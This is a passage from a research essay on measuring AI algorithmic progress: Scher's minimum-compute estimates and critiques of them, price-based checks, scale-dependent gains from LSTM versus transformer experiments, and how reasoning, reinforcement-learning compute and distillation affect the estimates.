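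Scher's December 2025 analysis avoids the compute slope. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For each score of 5, 10, 15 and so on, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope of each line shows how fast the minimum training compute used to reach that score fell.

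| Index score | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16x |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70x |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11x |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17x |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26x |
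| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17x |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000x |

The score levels of 50, 55 and 60 each had only two record-setting models and gave estimates of 2x, 11x and 6x a year. The median over all twelve levels is 16x a year. Scher also averaged the slopes using weights he chose by judgement, with zero weight on the top three levels, and got 57x, which he rounded to 60x.

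The median is the better summary because the weighted figure depends heavily on one row. Excluding the score of 45 gives 25x a year with the same weights, and also excluding the score of 25 gives 17x.

The rows are also not independent evidence, because a model that scores 45 counts for every lower level too. The lines for 15, 20 and 25 all end on the same day in July 2025, and those for 30 to 45 all end on the same day in September, presumably because the lines in each group end with the same efficient model.

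Scher checked the result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6e24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with 7.8e23 FLOP, an 11-fold reduction that corresponds to 47x a year. But the newer model reasons before answering and generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. This extra compute at inference offsets some of the reduction in training compute.

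### Why minima exaggerate progress

Using the lowest estimated compute at each capability level favors models whose compute was underestimated, as well as models that are efficient. An estimate that is far too low is likely to become the new minimum and pull the trend down, but one that is far too high usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach that level.

Suppose that methods don't improve, and every model that reaches a certain score takes 1e24 FLOP. Outsiders estimate each model's compute with random errors of the size that Epoch AI's "Likely" grade allows (10x either way). The first estimate is right on average, but the lowest of ten will typically be about 9x too low, and the lowest of twenty about 14x. If ten models reach the score within a year, an analyst who compares the first estimate with the lowest will typically find about 9x progress where there was none.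 With errors the size of the "Confident" grade, the spurious gain is still almost 3x.

This problem affected early versions of Scher's analysis, which gave around 200x a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute estimates for a couple of models. He corrected the estimates by hand after seeing how strongly they affected the trend. Moderate errors are harder to spot, and they bias the minimum in the same direction.

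Even with perfect compute figures, the minimum compute used to reach a given capability falls as more developers try. Given a 41x spread in efficiency among models from the same developer, the best of a hundred attempts will need much less compute than the best of ten, even if methods haven't improved. This fall is real for a regulator, since somebody did reach the capability with that little compute, but it overstates how fast methods improve.

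Mertens and colleagues, for example, looked for the smallest training run that reached an adjusted score of 15% on MMLU-Pro. The minimum fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers. The earliest model to pass 15% appeared in January 2023 and the data end in March 2025, so these falls correspond to at least 6x and 60x a year. The tenfold difference comes from including many more models, since the benchmark and the period are the same.

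The problem is worse over short periods. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reached 45 with far less estimated compute. Grok 3 had used more compute than the score required; methods had not improved tenfold in a week. Ho and colleagues describe the same problem with Grok 4 and GPT-5, which were released within a month of each other and differed fivefold in compute. Extrapolated over a year, that difference would become 5^12, or about 240 million times.

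### Closed models that drop out

A model without a compute estimate can't appear in the trend, and most such models are closed. When the missing model is an early one, the trend often starts at too high a level of compute. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 on the index but has no compute estimate, so GPT-4, which scored 21.5, counts as the first model to reach 5. GPT-4 used far more compute than a score of 5 requires, and the drop in compute from GPT-4 to a small modern model then looks like progress in reaching 5. Similarly, o1 plausibly reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it would have made the steepest line in the table less steep.

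Missing closed models can also hide progress. If OpenAI or Google has trained a small model very efficiently and disclosed nothing about it, the true minimum training compute is lower than the recorded minimum. One of Scher's critics expected this effect to be the larger one. Nobody can check this without the missing compute figures, so an estimate from this method mainly describes how fast open models catch up.

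### The critics and the leave-one-out test

That critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the compute-heavy models from the previous section, drove the result. When Scher removed both models and reran the analysis, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the drop in the weighted average was still big given that one model probably caused it.

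Scher also removed each record-setting model in turn and recalculated the records. At eight of the nine weighted levels, no single removal brought the rate below about 8x a year. At the ninth, a score of 10, the rate ranged from 1.2x to 10 million x depending on which of its three models was removed.

This is good evidence that no single model explains the high rates, but it isn't evidence against the bias from taking minima, because when one underestimated model is removed, the next-lowest estimate takes its place and is probably also too low. A better test would simulate data with a known software gain and realistic errors in compute, then check whether the method recovers that gain.

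The critic's broader complaint was that the results vary too much to trust. Using only the best compute estimates, the results for individual levels ranged from 1.2x to 19,000x a year. Using all the estimates, the result for one level was more than 10^16x. Scher replied that he didn't trust any particular number either, but that most of the results were above the 3x he had previously believed. His overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

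Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix and called it "quite unreliable". They grouped models into ten overlapping bands of similar capability and tracked the least compute within each band. The bands gave yearly compute reductions from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. Scher objected that their preferred estimate finds the compute slope from only twelve models, fewer than his method uses. That is a fair criticism of the family slopes, but a larger sample reduces random error without removing the bias from taking minima.

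The critic raised other problems that would push the estimate up. Developers may train newer models more heavily towards benchmarks, and newer models often use more compute per answer. The critic still agreed that 3x a year is too low for catch-up progress.

### The forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP of training compute. Alongside his estimate, Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least training compute used to reach 65 would be around 1.9e23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval of 1.9e22 to 1.9e24. Training a model with 3 billion active parameters on about 10 trillion tokens would take 1.9e23 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B.

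The forecast's date has passed, but the index it refers to has changed. On the edition that Artificial Analysis was using in September 2026, even the strongest models scored in the 50s, short of the forecast's 65. Read literally, the forecast would therefore fail for reasons unrelated to training compute.

Scher's forecast can't be checked until somebody runs recent small models on the ten benchmarks of the old edition and estimates their training compute. It would be easier to take DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the new edition and find the later model that matched it with the least training compute. But the new edition measures different skills, so this would test a related prediction rather than Scher's.

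Even a clean result would have been less informative than one might hope, because Scher's interval runs from 2x to 200x. The critic forecast 3e23 FLOP, or about 13x, with an interval of 6e22 to 1e24 FLOP that lies entirely inside Scher's.

### Prices as a cross-check

Developers publish what they charge to use a model, so prices offer a check that doesn't depend on estimates of training compute. If better methods allow a smaller model to match an older one, running it should cost less. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined price records from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to estimate how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. They priced the whole test, so a model with a low price per token gets no undue credit if it writes very long answers. Earlier estimates based on the price per token had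 found falls of up to 1,000x a year.

The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The cost of a given score fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7x on the mock AIME mathematics test and 4.7x on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 0.7x to 32x.

Prices also fall because chips improve and companies accept lower profits. To limit the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. These prices fell 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x on AIME. To account for better chips, the researchers assumed that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance drops by 30% a year, and so multiplied these rates by 0.7. That gives 3.2x a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x) and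 3.3x on AIME (1.4x to 7.9x).

Restricting the sample to the best models matters here as well. With all open-weight models included, the gain on GPQA Diamond after adjusting for hardware is 0.85x a year, so the cost of a given score rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than a cheap GPQA score, such as speed or other abilities. That is plausible, but selecting models for a low price also selects lucky results and temporary bargains. The rate also varies with capability, with prices falling 31x a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7x for the lowest.

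Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute a model uses per token rises with its size, and that its size rises roughly with the square root of its training compute. A 3x fall in running costs then corresponds to a 9x fall in training compute. Scher's median of 16x would reduce running costs 4x a year, which is well within both intervals. His 60x would reduce them about 7.7x, which is at or beyond the upper ends. The prices therefore fit 16x better than 60x, but the conversion is rough because a model that is cheap to run may still have taken a lot of compute to train.

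The difference between these rates greatly affects forecasts of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with no additional chips or staff. They did so in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. Efficiency in this model means the research done per unit of compute spent on running AI systems, so estimates based on prices are closer to this measure than estimates based on training compute.

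## When software gains depend on the amount of compute

All the estimates so far express software progress as a single yearly factor, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Under this assumption, a technique that cuts the compute for a small model to a third does the same for a model a million times larger. Earlier sections could therefore use one compute slope, k, for all methods.

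Some methods change the slope instead. Suppose that capability equals k times the natural log of compute, measured in multiples of a reference level, and that a new method raises k from 0.15 to 0.18. At 10 times the reference compute, the new method matches the capability that the old method reaches at 16 times, a saving of 1.6x. At 100 times the reference compute, the old method needs 250 times to match it, a saving of 2.5x. Researchers call such a gain scale-dependent. If a developer adopts this method and then only buys more chips, its models will look more and more efficient compared with the old ones, and an outsider may mistake this for a series of new discoveries.

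### Experiments on old and new designs

The best evidence that this has happened comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find out which inventions had produced the gain of about 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. They take that gain to cover 2012 to 2023.

First they ran ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. The largest saving, 1.9x, came from moving a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. A newer way of encoding word order saved 1.4x, and changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%.

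If these savings multiplied, four of the changes would together have saved 3.55x, but the researchers measured only 1.33x when they made all four at once. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T did. Old parts can work well together, so replacing them one by one exaggerates what each new part contributes. The ablations accounted for less than 10x in total, and the researchers estimated from other papers that innovations they hadn't tested contributed less than another 10x. That leaves most of the 22,000x unexplained.

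They then trained three designs in a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a transformer similar to the 2017 original, and an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before transformers. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. All the models learned from the same collection of web text, with about 40 tokens per parameter. For each design, the researchers fitted a curve to the lowest error reached at each level of training compute F:

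prediction error = 1.9 + A / F^α

The 1.9 is the irreducible error, and a larger α means that the rest falls faster as compute grows. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers therefore improve at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM falls further and further behind. The published constants give the following savings for the older transformer:

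| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same error (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | 6.5e15 | 6.5x |
| 1e17 | 2.9e18 | 29x |
| 1e20 | 2.8e22 | 280x |
| 1.3e22 | 1.8e25 | 1,400x |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the saving, although the design of the transformer stays the same.

The other scale-dependent change is in the balance between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published scaling laws, rather than by training models, that rebalancing reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOP, the compute level they use for 2023. The same formula gives a factor of only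 about 1.2 at 1e20 FLOP.

The move from LSTMs to transformers scaled using the 2020 approach accounts for 352x at that level. Multiplying by 3.7x for the Chinchilla rebalancing and about 2.6x for everything else gives 3,360x. On a log scale, where successive savings add up, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The total falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Better training data could explain some of the gap, but the researchers ran no experiments on data.

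### How far the extrapolation goes

The largest transformer in these experiments took about 2e17 FLOP to train, so the 2023 figure relies on extending the transformer curve by almost five orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve must be extended much further, from about 1e17 FLOP to more than 1e25, a scale at which nobody has trained an LSTM. Both curves fit the measured results very well, but that is weak evidence that they hold so far outside the measured range.

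Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the measured errors at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17x to over 2 million. The version of the paper they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gave a total of 6,930x, about twice the current figure.

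The finding that two changes account for most of the measured gain is more robust than the estimate of the total, because it held in all of these checks. It could still be wrong if the researchers didn't tune the LSTM as well as they could have. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Switching off dropout, a technique that older LSTMs relied on, lowered the error of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, so further tuning might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

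Gundlach and colleagues also assume that mixture-of-experts models save a constant 2x in compute over ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes this, citing one paper that estimates a saving of 7x at 1e22 FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 1e20 FLOP. In both papers the saving grows with compute. If either is right, Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of the progress depends on scale. Gains can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites evidence that filtering training data helps small training runs but that, with enough compute, it's best not to filter at all.

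Scale dependence also means that the rate of progress depends on what the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows every year. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at 2x relative to ordinary transformers.

### Compute first or software first

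The algorithmic share has a similar ambiguity. Suppose a developer adopts the method from the start of this section, which raises k from 0.15 to 0.18, and also increases its training compute from 10 to 100 times the reference level. Capability rises by 0.48 units, from 0.35 to 0.83. The share of this gain attributed to software depends on which change the analyst counts first.

| Order | Due to compute | Due to software | Software's share |
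|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 0.35 | 0.14 | 29% |
| Software first | 0.41 | 0.07 | 14% |

If compute is counted first, its tenfold increase adds 0.35 units on the old slope, and the new method then improves a large model. If software is counted first, the new method improves a small model, which it helps less, and the extra compute then adds more because the slope is steeper. About 0.07 units of the gain occur only because both changed, and the order determines whether that part is attributed to compute or software.

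More trend data can't settle this, because a trend includes only the old method with little compute and the new method with a lot, not the other two combinations. Both answers are correct even in this example, where all four combinations are known.

A common compromise is to average the results of the two orders, as the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues does with Shapley values. Here the average is 21%. Averaging splits the joint gain equally and keeps the analyst from picking the more convenient order. But 21% isn't the answer to any practical question about this developer. Without the extra compute, software would have added 0.07 units, the software-first figure. If the developer lost the new method but kept its chips, it would lose 0.14 units, the compute-first figure.

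Monitors who use the constant-k formula choose, without noticing, whether to count compute or software first. Taking k from a family trained with the old method counts compute first and gives a software share of 29%, while taking it from a newer family counts software first and gives 14%. Monitors who apply slopes from older open models to newer closed ones therefore count compute first, which gives software all of the joint gain if the closed models have steeper slopes.

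### Progress when compute stays small

Another way to study algorithmic progress is to measure it at a fixed scale. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, does roughly this. Contestants train a model with about 124 million active parameters to a fixed prediction error as fast as they can, using the same data and eight H100 chips. Gundlach later estimated from the records that the compute needed had fallen by about 1.6x a year. Almost all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, and running the chips more efficiently contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole competition.

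The yearly rate depends on a questionable choice of dates. Gundlach spread the total improvement of roughly 30x over seven years, or 1.6x a year, because the competition's starting point resembles GPT-2, from 2019. Contestants achieved it in about two years, which would be over 5x a year. The longer period is more sensible, since many of their ideas came from research published after 2019. Contestants may also have found tricks that work only on this task.

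The result is close to what the scaling experiments imply for small models. In an earlier version of those estimates, the gain at a fixed 1e18 FLOP was 155x from 2012 to 2023, or 1.58x a year. Forethought spreads the same 155x over 2017 to 2025 and finds that efficiency doubled about every 13 months, or grew 1.9x a year. With compute growing as it actually did, the doubling time over those years was about 7 months. Most of the 155x comes from one change, the switch to transformers, so it is weak evidence of how fast researchers now find new methods.

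Holding training data fixed leaves out improvements in data, which may be the largest source of progress. Gundlach's rough allowance for better data and better ways of using it brings the speedrun figure to about 2.2x a year. In a larger-scale example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Anson Ho puts the implied improvement at 2x to 5x a year. This comparison includes gains from data, post-training and any distillation, and it covers only one pair of models and one benchmark. But it's evidence that software can improve considerably at fixed compute, at least when measured by answering questions rather than predicting text.

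### Byrnes's critique and Ho's response

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses the scaling experiments to argue that people misread the well-known efficiency figures. He supposes that transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and changed nothing else until 2025, he argues, the 2024 study's method would still have shown another 10x gain from algorithms, although nobody had improved an algorithm in those seven years.

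A commenter doubted that the method would do this, because the study included many models from after 2018, trained at different times and with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the analysis should in principle find no progress. The objection is good, but the commenter acknowledged that compute and release date are hard to separate in these data. The study's equation also lets effective compute grow only with time, so it can't represent a method whose advantage grows with scale.

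Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than 10x since 2018. He treats data separately and gives no firm number for it. He says he isn't an expert, and other commenters listed many recent techniques that the experiments hadn't covered. One of the paper's researchers replied that most of these came after 2023, when their study ends.

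Byrnes also warns about double-counting. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that algorithmic progress was around 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that part of this is engineering that keeps larger clusters running efficiently. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. The company might call that a 1.5x algorithmic gain. An outsider who assumes constant utilisation has already included that 1.5x in their compute estimate, so multiplying the outsider's compute growth by the company's algorithmic gain would count it twice.

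Cost comparisons have the same problem. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a model called nanochat now matches it for $73, almost 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the drop could come from 6x cheaper hardware, 5x better learning algorithms, 2.5x better engineering and 8x better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, and together they account for 40x over seven years, or 1.7x a year. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show his view is possible but aren't evidence for it.

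In February 2026, Ho discussed the same experiments in his newsletter for Epoch AI, without mentioning Byrnes. He largely accepted that scale dependence had affected existing estimates, including his own. His best guess for software progress is 10x a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain, so Ho thinks something besides a steady supply of new algorithms must be involved.

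He didn't think the experiments settled what it was. He was wary of relying on one paper that extrapolated so far, and its estimate at the time, 2.23x a year, was well below his own. Scale dependence also can't explain the recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in compute. Ho thinks better data explains it more easily. This argument is strong for recent closed models if compute really did grow slowly.

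### What a compute cap would change

A software gain measured while compute was growing may shrink if that growth stops. Suppose a monitor has measured a gain of 5.3x a year, as in the calculation with the average Llama slope. Suppose also that the newer models benefit more from added compute than the Llama families do, by the same margin as transformers over LSTMs. Fivefold yearly growth in compute then contributes a factor of 1.7 a year to the measured gain without any new discovery. If compute is held constant, the software gain falls to 3.1x a year.

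The true reduction could be much smaller. The Llama models are already transformers, and Meta trained them after the Chinchilla correction, so neither change behind the 88% can explain why later models beat them. In the experiments, later improvements to transformers also hardly changed the slope. For estimates that start in 2023, scale dependence would have to come from something newer, such as mixture-of-experts designs or reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success. However, nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning vary with compute.

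DeepSeek-V3 illustrates how hard it is to predict progress when compute is limited. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips, and the final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with about 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as evidence that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of hardware, but adds that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale. The model therefore doesn't show how much better algorithms would help developers restricted to far smaller training runs.

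Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates suggest. One proposed treaty would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year. If much of that fall depended on growing compute, the cap would lose effectiveness more slowly and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Letting compute grow while limiting algorithmic progress would be harder than it seems, because scale-dependent methods become easier to spot as training runs grow. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM.

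Forethought also points out that the past might mislead in the other direction, because some methods may become useful only above a certain scale. If so, a developer stopped at today's compute might still find many methods that nobody could have noticed with the compute of 2018. Whitfill and colleagues' model, described earlier, predicts a slowdown for a different reason, which is that researchers need compute for their experiments. A cap on only large training runs would not affect many of those experiments, but it would still stop scale-dependent gains from growing.

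To forecast progress under a compute cap, a monitor would need models trained in different years with about the same compute, near the cap. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are one such pair, at about 3e23 FLOP. At the scale of the largest closed models, outsiders can't put together a reliable series of such models without better compute estimates.

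## Accounting for post-training, inference compute and distillation

The compute estimates used so far mostly cover pre-training. Epoch AI says that most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until around September 2024, when developers learned to scale up the training behind reasoning models. Scores now also rise through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at inference, training on the outputs of stronger models, and purchased data and training environments. A monitor who subtracts only the effect of pre-training compute will attribute all of those gains to software.

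### Reinforcement-learning compute

In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, on top of the usual 6 for training. If the developer trains on everything the model generates,

reinforcement-learning compute ≈ 8 × active parameters × generated tokens

Pre-training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6e24 FLOP. If the model then attempts a million tasks 16 times each and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning adds 1.3e23 FLOP, or about 2%. Developers of closed models don't publish the number or length of the attempts, so outsiders have to assume a percentage. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning used between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model.

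Leaving out reinforcement learning compute understates the growth in training compute and so overstates the software gain. The size of the error depends on how much reinforcement learning's share of total training compute has changed, since a constant share would cancel out. This table assumes that the share started at 1%.

| Final share of training compute | Software gain over the period is overestimated by |
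|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1x |
| 28% | 1.4x |
| 50% | 2x |
| 90% | 10x |

The best evidence on what share of compute should go to reinforcement learning comes from small models that play chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), researchers pre-trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They fitted a scaling law to results from 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. According to that law, the best share rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

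If developers of frontier models used similar shares, leaving out reinforcement learning would inflate the software gain by at most 1.4x, which is small compared with the uncertainty in k. But the largest budget in the extrapolation was 1e21 FLOP, about 500,000 times less than Grok 4's training compute. The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found the same link between pre-training and later gains, but they didn't look for the best split for that model.

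The share could also rise quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months. After that, it couldn't grow much faster than the total budget, so the correction matters most in the year or two after developers start scaling up reasoning training.

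Estimates based on chips and running time can have the opposite error. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, which involves generating text and so uses chips less efficiently. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%. Suppose a run spends half its time on reinforcement learning at 10% of peak speed and half on pre-training at 40%. A monitor who assumes 40% for the whole run will overestimate the compute by 1.6x and underestimate the software gain by the same factor.

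Reinforcement learning also affects what a higher score means. In the chess experiments, it steadily increased the percentage of puzzles that models solved on a single attempt. For the larger models, it barely changed the percentage they solved at least once in 16 attempts, and further pre-training often raised that percentage more. Most benchmarks score single attempts, so part of a rise in scores can come from models more reliably solving problems they could already solve occasionally. That's valuable to users, but anyone monitoring whether models can solve new kinds of problems should also score repeated attempts.

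The chess models pre-trained on more data also learned faster from reinforcement learning. This is small-scale evidence for Forethought's suspicion that the benefits of reinforcement learning depend on scale. If the same is true of frontier models, a k estimated from Llama models without reasoning training is too low for them, and the estimated software gain is too high.

### How much reasoning models gained

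Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) expresses the gain from reasoning as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for one developer's models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score, and divided it by the pre-training compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably built on.

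On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 gained about 9x over GPT-4o. The researchers repeated the calculation on a mock version of AIME and on MATH Level 5, and with other reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The results ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. OpenAI's reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, so the usual method of subtracting growth in training compute would attribute nearly all of this gain to software.

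The capability index of Ho and colleagues gives results of a similar size. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28 at its high reasoning setting. With k = 0.168, that difference corresponds to a factor of exp(0.51 / 0.168), or 21x. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest reasoning scores 2.22, which corresponds to a factor of 4.4x.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally. In a total gain of 10x, that would mean about 3.2x from each, because the factors multiply. The training share also includes some extra inference, since even without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended reasoning increased its output by another 10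 to 20 times.

The 10x estimate calls for caution for two main reasons. First, nobody outside the companies knows which model each reasoning model was built on. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and the Claude comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Second, methods were improving within each model family as compute grew, which makes the fitted curve too steep. Matching a reasoning model therefore seems to take less compute than it really would, so the estimate may be too low.

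The gain also depends heavily on the subject. With its longest reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Among the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, and most showed gains of more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photo was taken. An index with many maths tests will therefore show a larger software gain than one built around writing, for the same models.

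### Whether inference compute counts as software

The argument for counting gains from reasoning training as algorithmic progress is that the definition refers only to training compute, and reasoning models reach old capabilities with much less of it. These models also benefit from long answers only because developers found a way to train them to reason. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic listed reasoning training among the reasons the estimate was too high, and Scher asked why that should be a limitation.

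The argument against counting gains from inference compute as software progress is that inference compute is still compute, and somebody pays for it every time the model answers. The subtraction is supposed to separate compute from software, and it fails if the effects of inference compute are counted as software. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required models that cost more to use. By their standard, a model that needs 20 times as many tokens to get a better score may not be more efficient.

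How much of the gain from longer reasoning to count as algorithmic progress depends on how often people will use the model. If reasoning lengthens the average answer of the earlier model with 100 billion active parameters from 500 to 10,000 tokens, each answer takes an extra 1.9e15 FLOP, which is negligible next to the 6e24 FLOP of pre-training. But at a billion answers a day, the extra inference exceeds the pre-training compute in just over three days. A regulator worried about someone using a model for a single attack should therefore count the whole gain, while someone forecasting the cost of routine office work should not.

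A monitor can report gains measured at two inference settings. Scores with reasoning switched off, or with a fixed token limit, give the software gain at roughly constant inference compute. Scores at the highest reasoning setting give the gain in what the model can do without a limit on inference compute. The difference shows how much of the gain needs extra inference. The constant-compute figure may be somewhat too low, because a model trained to reason at length can do badly when it isn't allowed to.

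### Distillation and synthetic data

The usual compute figure for a distilled model excludes the compute used to train and run its teacher, which can be large. Suppose a developer uses 1e24 FLOP to train a student on a trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 500 billion active parameters. Generating the tokens took another 1e24 FLOP, and training the teacher took 1e26 FLOP. The student's compute is therefore 1e24 FLOP for its own training, 2e24 FLOP with data generation, and about 1e26 FLOP with the teacher's training as well.

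These figures differ by a factor of 100, and so do the software gains calculated from them. For catch-up progress, the first two are reasonable because the teacher already exists. For frontier progress, the teacher's compute belongs in the total if the developer trained the teacher mainly to produce data. If the developer also sold the teacher as a product, any split of its compute between the two uses is arbitrary, and a monitor can only give lower and upper bounds.

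Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run, and other sources of compute could distort that relationship. Scher kept them because distillation is one way developers catch up. Each choice suits its study's question, but dropping distilled models works only if outsiders can identify them, and closed developers rarely say how they made their training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception. According to Epoch AI, Dario Amodei said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training.

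Distillation can also improve a model without noticeably raising its estimated training compute. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Even at 5,000 tokens each, that's about 65 billion tokens, under 1% of a 10-trillion-token training set. Adding the compute used to generate them would hardly change an estimate of the training compute for MiniMax's models, though the exchanges may have improved those models considerably.

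A company's total research budget limits how much compute could have gone into synthetic data. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data. If OpenAI had spent all of the rest on synthetic data for its released models, their true compute would have been about ten times the usual estimate. That is an extreme upper bound, and the undercount would affect the estimated software gain only if the ratio of true to estimated compute had changed over time.

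### Data and environments that developers buy

Developers also buy expert-written examples and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments, and that Surge AI, one of the suppliers, had revenue of over $1 billion. Better data counts as software under the definition used here, so it doesn't make the yearly factor wrong. But someone monitoring progress could easily mistake gains from purchased data for gains from new research ideas.

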